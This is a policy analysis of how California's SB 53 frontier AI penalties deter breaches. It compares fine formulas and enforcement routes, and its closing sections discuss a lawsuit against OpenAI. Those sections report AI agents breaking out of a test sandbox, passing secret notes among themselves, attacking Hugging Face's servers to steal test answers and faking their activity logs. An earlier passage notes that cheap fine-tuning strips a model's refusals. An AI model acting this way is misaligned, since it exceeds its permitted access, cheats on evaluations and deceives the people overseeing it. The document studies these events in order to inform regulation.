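| Developer | Yearly revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Gain from ten early days | Total fine needed if violators pay one time in three | Total fine needed if violators pay one time in five |
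|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | $30 billion | 17.5 minutes | $41 million | $123 million | $205 million |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 10.5 minutes | $68 million | $205 million | $342 million |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 6.5 minutes | $111 million | $333 million | $555 million |

A fixed cap also deters less as companies grow, which is the main argument for fines based on revenue. Anthropic had $2.5 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026, according to Oreskovic. At those rates, the company took more than two and a half hours to bring in $1 million when California's legislature settled on that amount in September 2025, and about 12 minutes a year later.

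### How likely a penalty is

Nobody has measured p for frontier AI laws, since no court has yet imposed a penalty under one. The closest evidence comes from corporate fraud. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud at large American companies is never detected.

Dyck and his colleagues estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest American accounting firms, after the Enron scandal. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors quickly, and those auditors, along with investors and journalists, examined the clients' accounts with unusual suspicion. If these clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra fraud found among them indicates how much stays hidden elsewhere. Dyck and his colleagues concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to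 light in normal times. The true share may be lower, because even suspicious auditors miss some fraud.

A one-in-three chance of detection is a reasonable upper limit for a breach that a developer is trying to hide, although the comparison with listed companies is loose. Listed companies have mandatory outside auditors, a federal regulator that can demand documents, and short sellers who profit from exposing lies. SB 53 provides none of these. But there are few frontier developers, researchers watch them closely, and some of their employees joined because they worry about the risks the law covers. Outsiders can also test a released model, which they can't do with a company's accounts.

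A detected breach may not lead to a penalty. If people detect a third of hidden breaches and the state secures a penalty in three out of five of those cases, the chance that a hidden breach leads to a penalty is one in five, the lower of the two figures in the table. With a one-in-three chance of a penalty and a likely maximum of $2 million, the expected penalty for the skipped test is about $670,000. The developer in the example would earn that much extra from about four hours of early release.

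The chance of a fine, p, is much higher for breaches the public can see, such as a missing transparency report. The developer can hardly deny such a breach, so p depends almost entirely on whether the Attorney General sues.

### When the harm exceeds what a firm can pay

Raising a fine beyond a company's assets adds no deterrence, because the company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell analyzed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm with $10 billion in assets that risks causing $100 billion of damage can lose only $10 billion, so it will take about as much care as it would if the possible damage were $10 billion.

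The disasters that SB 53 is meant to prevent could do more harm than even the richest developers could pay for. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that rate, an event that killed 10,000 people would do $130 billion of harm, as much as OpenAI has on its balance sheet, according to Forlini. An event that killed 100,000 would do $1.3 trillion of harm, more than OpenAI's reported valuation. That valuation also overstates what victims could collect, since the shares would probably be worth much less after such an event. Other creditors would have claims too. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity.

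Dividing the harm by p, the probability that a violator pays, means the penalty reaches the limit at a lower level of harm. If violators pay one time in five, a harm-based penalty for a violation that did $26 billion of harm would use up the whole $130 billion.

So the threat of paying for a catastrophe afterward cannot give a developer enough reason to prevent it. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that governments have a stronger case for setting safety rules in advance when firms could not pay for all the damage they might do. SB 53 partly follows that approach by penalizing a breach of the framework before anyone is hurt. Such a penalty only has to outweigh the gain from the breach. For the developer in the example, that means a penalty between $41 million and $205 million, which it could easily afford. The limit on what companies can pay therefore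 does not justify a cap as low as $1 million.

### Whether customers and investors punish more than the state

Defenders of a low cap can answer that the fine is only a small part of what a violator loses. A lawsuit by the Attorney General is front-page news, and customers may leave, investors may demand a lower price, and talented staff may go elsewhere. For companies worth more than $1 trillion, even a tiny drop in value would be enough to deter a violation. In the table, the fine needed to deter OpenAI is $205 million if violators pay one time in three, which is less than one-fiftieth of 1 percent of its reported valuation. If getting caught skipping a safety test reliably lowered a company's value by even that much, the size of the fine would hardly matter.

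Financial economists have measured such losses from the fall in a company's share price when news of misconduct breaks. They subtract the part of the fall that reflects fines, settlements and the correction of false figures. The remainder is an estimate of lost reputation, meaning the business investors expect the company to lose, or to do on worse terms, because people trust it less.

Jonathan Karpoff, D. Scott Lee and Gerald Martin applied this method in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) to 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and reputational losses were more than 7.5 times as large as all legal penalties combined. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when its misreporting became public, plus another $3.08,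 of which $2.71 was due to lost reputation.

Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly got a very different result for pollution in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). Companies that broke environmental laws lost market value too, but the losses were about the same size as their fines, damages and clean-up costs, so little or none of the loss was reputational.

The usual explanation is that the victims are different. Investors who learn that a company has falsified its accounts have been cheated, and will demand a higher return next time. The people who live downstream from a factory are mostly not its customers, so most cannot take their business elsewhere. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo tested this explanation in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), using penalties against British financial firms. They found that reputational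 losses were nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but found no such loss when it had hurt outsiders.

The harm from an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on outsiders. The victims of a biological attack may have had no dealings with the company whose model helped make the weapon. A developer that skips a biological-weapons test, or skimps on safeguards its customers never see, is in much the same position as a polluter. Customers may even prefer weaker safeguards if stronger ones make the model slower or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

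Some breaches are closer to false accounting. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems has good reason to care whether the developer lied about its cybersecurity tests. Investors may wonder what else the company has lied about. The loss of trust is probably greatest for a developer that advertises its caution, as Anthropic did when it told the committee in a letter supporting SB 53 that the act would formalize practices it already followed. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so investors can react within minutes. OpenAI, which plans to list its shares in 2027, faces that kind of judgment only when it raises money.

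In the quarter of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's revenue was nearly 50 percent higher than in the quarter before, according to The Straits Times. Growth stalled in the autumn, at least partly because users disliked a new model, according to reports that Forlini summarizes. She also describes strong competition. Neither explanation has to do with safety. This is weak evidence, because sales might have grown even faster without the break-in, and the state's lawsuit is only weeks old. But the case looks more like the pollution pattern than the accounting one.

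Publicity can lead customers to punish a developer only if they learn which developer did what, and SB 53 withholds some of that information. The Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymized and aggregated form. The committee told legislators that the public summaries would not reveal which developer a report concerned.

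Reputational damage therefore probably adds a good deal to the fine when a developer lies to its customers or investors about something that affects them, but much less when the developer saves money by risking strangers' lives, which is what these laws exist to prevent.

### Cheap documents and costly safeguards

The same $1 million cap applies to duties that cost very different amounts to carry out. Suppose a transparency report costs $200,000 in staff and lawyers' time. A developer that left it out would save that amount, but a one-in-four chance of paying the full fine is an expected penalty of $250,000, so the developer would be better off writing the report.

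An expensive safeguard can cost more than the expected penalty for skipping it. Ten days of delay costs the developer in the example about $41 million, while the expected penalty is under $1 million and the breach is easy to hide. So a company that weighed only fines would publish every document on time and skip the safeguards that cost more than the fine.

Even if every developer complied with the filing rules, the state would learn little about whether the fines work. Several developers were publishing frameworks and system cards before any law required them to, as Anthropic pointed out in its letter to the committee. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about safeguards, not missing documents.

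Filing can still make it harder to skip a safeguard. A developer that skips a test must either admit it in the report it has to publish or write something misleading. An admission gives the state evidence. A false report usually takes several people to produce: the engineers who know the test never ran, the managers who approved the release, and the staff who drafted the text. Any of them could tell the Attorney General, so the more people know, the less the company can count on a low p.

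## Other ways to set the penalty

A fixed cap deters less as a company grows, so some legislators have instead tied the penalty to the company's turnover, the cost of training its model, the length of the breach or the profit from it. Each formula can be tested on the $30 billion developer that gained about $41 million by releasing a model ten days early. To deter that breach, the fine would have to be about $41 million if the developer were certain to pay, and about $205 million if violators pay one time in five.

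### A share of turnover

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fine providers of general-purpose AI models for intentional or negligent violations. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for breaching the act's main duties, giving the Commission misleading information, refusing it access to a model or ignoring measures it has requested. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

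For the example developer, 3 percent of turnover is $900 million. A fine of that size would make the early release unprofitable even if the developer had only about a one in 22 chance of paying it.

Turnover is a rough measure of what a company gains from a breach. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, although most of that revenue came from advertising. The cap also lags when a company grows very fast. In EU competition and data protection law, the cap is based on turnover in the year before the decision. If the same holds for the AI Act, a decision against Anthropic in December 2026 would use its 2025 revenue, while a decision a month later would use its 2026 revenue, which was more than ten times higher.

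### What European regulators impose in practice

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, has a similar formula with a higher ceiling of 4 percent of turnover or €20 million. Regulators have seldom imposed fines near that ceiling.

In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, one of the largest fines under the GDPR. Meta's revenue the year before was about $117 billion, so the fine was a little over a quarter of the maximum. In 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million, about 1 percent of the maximum for Google.

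A proposed fine can shrink greatly before it becomes final. In July 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million for a breach of customers' data. The final penalty in October 2020 was £20 million, about 4 percent of the maximum. The regulator took off only £4 million because of the pandemic.

If the Commission used the same fractions of its AI Act maximum, the example developer would face these fines:

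| Fraction of the maximum | Fine on the example developer | Expected penalty if violators pay one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 27 percent | $243 million | $49 million |
| British Airways, about 4 percent | $37 million | $7 million |
| Google, about 1 percent | $10 million | $2 million |

Only the Meta fraction would outweigh a $41 million gain. A one-in-five chance of a fine may also be too high an estimate. The privacy group noyb calculated from regulators' own statistics that 1.3 percent of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Many of those cases were minor complaints, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a serious, proven breach leads to a fine. Still, a legislator who wants fines of $205 million probably has to set the maximum well above that.

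### A share of training cost

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, calculated at average cloud prices, and at 30 percent for later violations. The penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a test might therefore have owed nothing under this clause until the violation led to one of those harms or an imminent threat.

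Suppose the example developer's model took 10^26 operations to train, the point at which SB 53 begins to apply. With chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, training would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. The first violation would carry a penalty of at most $14 million and the second $42 million, so the skipped test and the false report together could cost $56 million. That is more than the gain, but it would deter the developer only if the chance of having to pay were at least about three in four. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the two violations would carry penalties of up to $400 million in total.

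Unlike SB 53's penalty, the formula reaches a company that has no sales yet. But it has the same weakness as the computing threshold. A developer that finds a cheaper way to make a dangerous model also gets a smaller maximum fine. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected more generally that it set strict rules by a model's size and took too little account of whether anyone was using the model in risky settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

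### A sum for each day

New York charges $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. If the example developer corrected its breach after 90 days, it would owe $90,000, about as much revenue as it brings in every minute and a half.

A daily charge can be much larger if it is based on revenue. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the Commission can charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with certain decisions. For the example developer, that is $4.1 million a day, which happens to equal the extra revenue it earns from each day of early release. If a court charged it for all 90 days, the total would be $370 million.

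Daily charges suit a breach that continues until the company corrects it, such as a missing report. They also make longer concealment more expensive, which partly makes up for the difficulty of catching it. They suit a skipped test less well, because the law has to specify when the breach ends. The charge is $41 million if the breach ends when the ten days are over, but it could be many times higher if the breach lasts until the developer runs the test.

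### Surrender of the profit

A court can also make a violator hand over what it gained, which lawyers call disgorgement. Because this penalty only equals the gain, a company that isn't always caught still profits on average. With a one-in-five chance of paying, the example developer would expect to hand over $8.2 million of its $41 million gain. Disgorgement therefore needs an added fine or a multiple. US federal criminal law allows fines of up to twice the gross gain from an offense. Twice $41 million would be enough to deter the developer only if the chance of paying were at least one in two.

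The gain is also hard to prove. The state would have to show how much the developer would have sold with its old model, using figures the developer holds. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a securities fraud case, the US Supreme Court generally limited disgorgement to profits after legitimate expenses. If a tenth of the example developer's extra revenue were profit, a court following that rule would take $4.1 million.

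Sometimes a regulator orders a company to delete its product instead. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. A developer that had to delete a frontier model would lose far more than ten days of extra sales, so a court would probably consider such an order only for serious misconduct.

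The formulas compare as follows for the skipped test and the false report, with a 90-day breach where time matters.

| Formula | Maximum for the example developer | Lowest chance of paying at which it deters |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, two violations | $2 million | Never deters |
| $1,000 a day | $90,000 | Never deters |
| SB 1047, $140 million training cost | $56 million | 73 percent |
| Surrender of the gain | $41 million | 100 percent |
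| Twice the gain | $82 million | 50 percent |
| 5 percent of daily turnover | $370 million | 11 percent |
| AI Act, 3 percent of yearly turnover | $900 million | 5 percent |

### Orders to change or stop

An order to stop selling a model can cost a company more than a fine, and nobody has to calculate the company's gain first. If the example developer had to withdraw its new model and go back to the old one, it would lose $4.1 million in revenue a day. A ten-day suspension would cancel the gain from releasing ten days early. If the state caught only one such breach in five, the suspension would have to last 50 days. The penalty grows with the company's size because a larger company loses more each day. But customers who rely on the model would also lose it, even though they did nothing wrong.

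Such an order is usually an injunction, in which a court tells a company to do something or stop doing it. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, but California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. SB 1047 would have allowed injunctions directly. A reader of Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* asked whether a developer could escape a lawsuit by having no safety protocol. Someone pointed out in the comments that failing to publish one would violate the statute, so the state could seek an injunction.

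Settlements often require a company to change its practices as well as pay a penalty. In October 2026 the ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million in civil penalties to settle claims that its app gave users no way to opt out of the sale of their personal information. It also had to add an opt-out and tell Californians about their right to use it, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). A similar settlement with an AI developer could require it to run a test it had skipped, which may benefit the public more than the fine.

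Courts can be slow, so some laws let an agency act before a court does. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a provider that does not comply risks a fine under Article 101.

### The California bills of December 2026

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced several bills that would give the state comparable powers. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. The two bills that matter most for enforcement are AB 1, the ASSURE Act, and SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would probably have to go to court over violations, sponsors both.

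AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 by letting the Governor's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or make a developer disclose information about one, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials could stop the training of a model in an emergency.

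The bill would also define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of one with revenue above $500 million. A company that had raised billions but sold nothing would no longer escape the heavier duties. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

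*California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) describes a more aggressive bill, SB 27, which would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to AI that builds more capable successors. It would also make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. The office could also limit the deployment of frontier models, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Before imposing such limits, it would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. These limits would bind even developers that had broken no rule, so they are advance regulation rather than punishment.

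*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the bills section by section and lists a penalty clause in each. Mowshowitz describes AB 1 as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". The summary from Bauer-Kahan's office gives no dollar amounts for AB 1's penalties, and neither White nor Focal News gives any for SB 27. The amounts may change before a vote, as they did twice with SB 53.

An emergency order is weak if the penalty for ignoring it is small. Suppose an order told the example developer to shut down all its models, and the total penalty for ignoring it was $1 million. The developer would lose more than that by obeying for 18 minutes. A court could still back the order with an injunction. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the penalty for intentionally violating an injunction is up to $6,000 a day, which is trivial for a developer this large, but a judge can also hold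 the people responsible in contempt and jail them.

### Models that anyone can download

A stop order works on a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can shut it down for every customer at once. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall or disable those copies.

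This happened quickly with Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 the company offered the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan, and although Meta asked websites to remove copies, the model remained easy to find. Safeguards in a published model are also hard to preserve. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that less than $200 of additional training removed most of a later Meta model's refusals.

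SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. An early version of the bill kept the original developer responsible for safety when another company built on its model. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* gives the example of a company building on Meta's Llama-3 400B, where Meta would have remained responsible.

An order issued after a model is published can still stop the developer from releasing the next version, and it may persuade large cloud companies to stop offering the current one. But anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep using it. To prevent that, the state would have to act before release, for instance when the developer completes the risk assessment that AB 1 would require. After release, the state can only penalize the company for that version, so the penalty formula matters again. A company that gives a model away may earn almost nothing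 from it directly, so having to surrender the profit from it would be a very light penalty, while a fine set as a share of turnover would still be large.

### Penalties for executives

SB 53 penalizes the developer, not the people who run it. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while an executive who skipped a test to launch early may already have collected a bonus for the launch. Some other laws penalize individuals, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies to certify their financial reports. One who willfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. An equivalent law for AI would require a named executive to sign the transparency report.

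Polinsky and Shavell considered when it is worthwhile to punish employees as well as their company in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993). A company that pays for all the harm it does has good reason to discipline its staff. But the worst it can usually do is fire them, which is not enough to deter some misconduct. The argument applies more strongly to AI, where a company could not pay for a catastrophe and may have encouraged the decision that caused it.

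Personal liability has its own problems. Companies often reimburse executives for fines and legal costs, so prison is the main threat left, and prosecutors have to prove what one person knew. In a company where hundreds of people work on a release, the person who signs may also have little power over the launch date.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes combining these sanctions in a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator persuades a company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one. At the top, it suspends the company's license and finally revokes it. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down to milder measures.

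They argue that companies break rules for different reasons. Some misunderstand the rule, and a heavy fine would only make them resentful and legalistic. Others break it deliberately because they expect to gain, and persuasion alone would let them get away with it. A regulator often cannot tell which kind it faces, so it starts by cooperating and escalates if the company takes advantage. Severe sanctions make mild ones effective, because a company that knows the regulator can suspend its license has good reason to answer a warning letter.

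California recently added one such step for insurers. From January 2027, the state can fine an insurer up to $20,000 per violation for failing to fix problems found in a state examination, according to *California Insurance Law Holds Insurers Accountable for Exam Violations* (Alin, 2026). An insurer that fixes the problems avoids the fine. The trade groups that wanted 60 days to correct violations of SB 53 were asking for something similar, which would be sensible for a wrong address or a late form.

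For the pyramid to work, the regulator has to see whether the company complied after each step so it knows when to escalate. It needs several sanctions of increasing severity, since a regulator with only one drastic penalty will rarely dare to use it, and companies will notice that reluctance. It also has to deal with the same companies repeatedly and have enough staff and independence to carry out its threats. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that regulators who cooperate with companies could end up serving them. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the power to take part in negotiations.

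Frontier AI easily meets the condition of repeated dealings, because a handful of developers each release several models a year. SB 53 fails most of the other conditions. No agency can inspect a developer to check whether a warning worked, and the sanctions stop at $1 million per violation. AB 1 would fill some of these gaps by having state-assigned evaluators observe compliance and by adding emergency orders near the top of the scale of sanctions. The strongest sanctions would still not be fully effective for a model whose weights the developer had already published.

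### How large a fine the constitution allows

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution and Article I of California's constitution both prohibit excessive fines. The leading federal case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), concerned a man whose only offense was failing to report $357,144 in lawful cash when he tried to leave the country. The Supreme Court held that taking all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to that offense. A developer that forgot to file a document could make a similar argument against a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars.

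In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), the California Supreme Court adapted the federal test. The company had given free cigarettes to 14,834 people at six public events, and the trial judge had imposed about $14.8 million in penalties. The Supreme Court upheld the finding that the company had broken the law but sent the case back for further consideration of whether the amount was excessive. It named the four factors that the appeal court later applied to Johnson & Johnson: culpability, harm, penalties under similar statutes and ability to pay.

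Suppose California adopted the EU's 3 percent and a judge imposed the full $900 million on the example developer. Two of the considerations would favor the state, because the developer skipped the test deliberately and can afford the fine. The other two would favor the developer, because the fine would be far larger than both the expected harm and the penalties in other states. If nobody was hurt and the breach added a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion in damage, the fine would be 900 times the expected harm. New York and Illinois would allow at most $4 million each for the same conduct. A fine of $205 million would be easier to defend, since the state could show that it equals the developer's gain divided by its chance of having to pay. Courts also give weight to a legislature's judgment about what an offense deserves. The constitution therefore probably rules out the largest turnover-based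 fines for minor breaches, but it allows a cap far above $1 million.

### Whether heavy fines discourage disclosure

These laws depend on what developers reveal about themselves, and a company that might owe $900 million has more reason to hide a problem. Bauer-Kahan's office acknowledges that much of what the public knows about recent incidents in which developers lost control of models came from voluntary reports. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI admitted to 79 other incidents in which models escaped its control or accessed outside networks, according to Focal News. If each admission could have led to a very large fine, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised it to say less.

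SB 53 penalizes the failure to report an incident rather than the incident itself, which makes the danger smaller. But a report can still reveal that the developer broke its framework, and fear of that could keep a company from reporting.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a violator who confesses should pay slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent. If a developer gains $41 million from a hidden breach and has a one in five chance of paying a $205 million fine, silence costs it $41 million on average. It would do better to confess if it could pay $40 million instead. The state would then learn about the breach without investigating, and the law would still take away nearly all of the gain. This requires a higher maximum than SB 53's, which is likely $2 million. Under that maximum, the developer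 would pay just under $400,000 to confess and keep almost all of its $41 million.

The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly waives the part of a penalty that reflects the seriousness of the offense if a company discovers the violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, generally within 60 days. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule.

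Lowering fines for companies that report their own violations would not discourage vague frameworks, and raising fines would give companies more reason to write them. Legislators who raise fines would therefore also need to set minimum standards for what companies promise in their frameworks. AB 1 would add what Bauer-Kahan's office calls "substantive requirements" to SB 53's disclosure rules.

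## Enforcement by attorneys general

Only the Attorney General can ask a court for SB 53's penalty, so enforcing the act depends on one office to find a breach, decide that it is worth a lawsuit and prove it. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is elected and heads the state's Department of Justice. He can also sue under much older laws against unfair business practices, as he did when he sued OpenAI in November 2026.

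### How a breach comes to light

Developers send their incident reports to Cal OES, which mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Cal OES does not have to forward the reports, so the attorney general, the only official who can sue, may never hear of an incident unless Cal OES staff see a legal problem in it.

After the Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026, there was no mandatory report to pass on. OpenAI had been testing how well its experimental models could hack. AI agents, which pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision, exploited a software flaw to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret notes. Some 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to steal the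 answers to the test. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident clearly does not fit the hack. The part covering loss of control of a model does not apply because nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

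The remaining possibility is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. OpenAI's best defense would be that the episode did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is arguable. A court would not have to accept Cal OES's view, but a judge would probably hesitate to fine a company for not reporting something that the agency in charge thought it did not have to report.

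Late amendments to SB 53 had made this outcome more likely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said they limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". A broader definition might have covered a loss of control in which nobody was injured. Fortune reported that OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 but asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026. One expert told the magazine that a tougher law might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

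Without a mandatory report, the Attorney General depends for information on employees, watchdog groups, journalists and victims such as Hugging Face. Reuters, for example, connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Except for employees, these sources are better at noticing harm to outsiders than at noticing that a developer skipped a test. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

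### What a subpoena can reach

California's Government Code lets the Attorney General issue subpoenas for documents, written answers and testimony under oath before filing a lawsuit. The office doesn't need evidence of a violation first. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion that someone is breaking the law, or just to make sure that nobody is. California courts take a similar view, asking whether the agency has authority over the subject, whether the demand is reasonably specific and whether the information is relevant. If a company refuses, the Attorney General can ask a judge to order it to comply.

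In the earlier example of the skipped biological-weapons test, investigators could subpoena the developer's internal records of the launch and question its engineers under oath. Knowingly destroying evidence to keep it from an investigation is a crime, so a subpoena also gives the developer a strong reason to keep logs that SB 53 does not require.

A subpoenaed company searches its own files, and its lawyers decide what to withhold or redact. The title of Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates that California was not the first state to do so. California Attorney General Bonta disclosed his subpoena on October 1. Six weeks later he told the court that OpenAI had replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had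 engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so.

During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which was more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Voluntary reviews had revealed less about the company's own conduct. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the break-in with OpenAI's permission but agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how well it had responded, Mission Local reports. OpenAI also limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behavior as early as May. An attorney general can use a subpoena to ask about matters that a company would exclude from a voluntary review.

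Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce his subpoenas, but he filed a suit instead. A suit gives the state the wider powers of civil discovery, including the power to demand to inspect and test the other side's electronic information. The state might use that power to ask for access to a model itself, though OpenAI would probably object on security grounds.

### From a decision to sue to a judgment

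Nobody can force the Attorney General to sue. The office has to weigh the evidence and the seriousness of the breach against the other work its lawyers could do. It may also have to decide quickly under SB 53. The act sets no deadline for suing, so California's general one-year limit on suits for penalties owed to the state probably applies. The limit under the Unfair Competition Law is four years. A developer that hid a skipped test for 13 months might escape SB 53's penalty unless a court counted the year from when the state discovered the breach.

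To win the penalty for the skipped test, the state would have to show that the defendant is a large frontier developer, that it trained the model with enough computing power, that the framework in force that day promised the test, and that nobody ran it. In a civil case, the state normally has to show only that each point is more likely than not to be true. The developer could concede most of these points and argue that a different evaluation satisfied the promise. The state would then need an expert to explain to a judge why the two tests were not equivalent.

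Whether a judge or a jury decides the case may also depend on which law the state sues under. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that a judge decides government suits for penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. No court has ruled on whether the same is true of suits under SB 53.

A full case can take years. California sued Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh in May 2016, and the company's last appeal failed in February 2023. At that pace, the OpenAI case would end in 2033. Garrett Baker, commenting on a LessWrong post about the suit, thought the case was unlikely to move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction. Such an order temporarily binds a company while the case continues.

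SB 53's penalty clause does not mention injunctions. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court made temporary orders easier for governments to get when the law they are enforcing specifically provides for injunctions. In those cases, if the government will probably win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The Unfair Competition Law provides for injunctions, so the Attorney General could rely on that presumption under that law, but probably not under SB 53 alone.

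Most cases settle. A settlement can take effect within months, and a judge can enforce it if it becomes a court order. But companies usually settle without admitting that they broke the law, so the case produces no ruling on what a framework's words mean. If California settled the first few cases under SB 53 this way, developers would learn what the Attorney General was willing to accept but not what the act requires.

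### Whether consumer-protection law is the stronger tool

As far as the public record shows, no attorney general has brought a claim under SB 53. The front page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of the community. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists the claims in detail, and none is under SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices, that developing such capable models without adequate safeguards was unfair, and that the danger to anyone with an internet-connected computer is a public nuisance. It asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender profits, repay money and pay $2,500 per violation.

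Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

The state has accused OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 penalizes. But to bring a claim under SB 53, the state would have to show that those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. It could add such a claim later if discovery produced the evidence.

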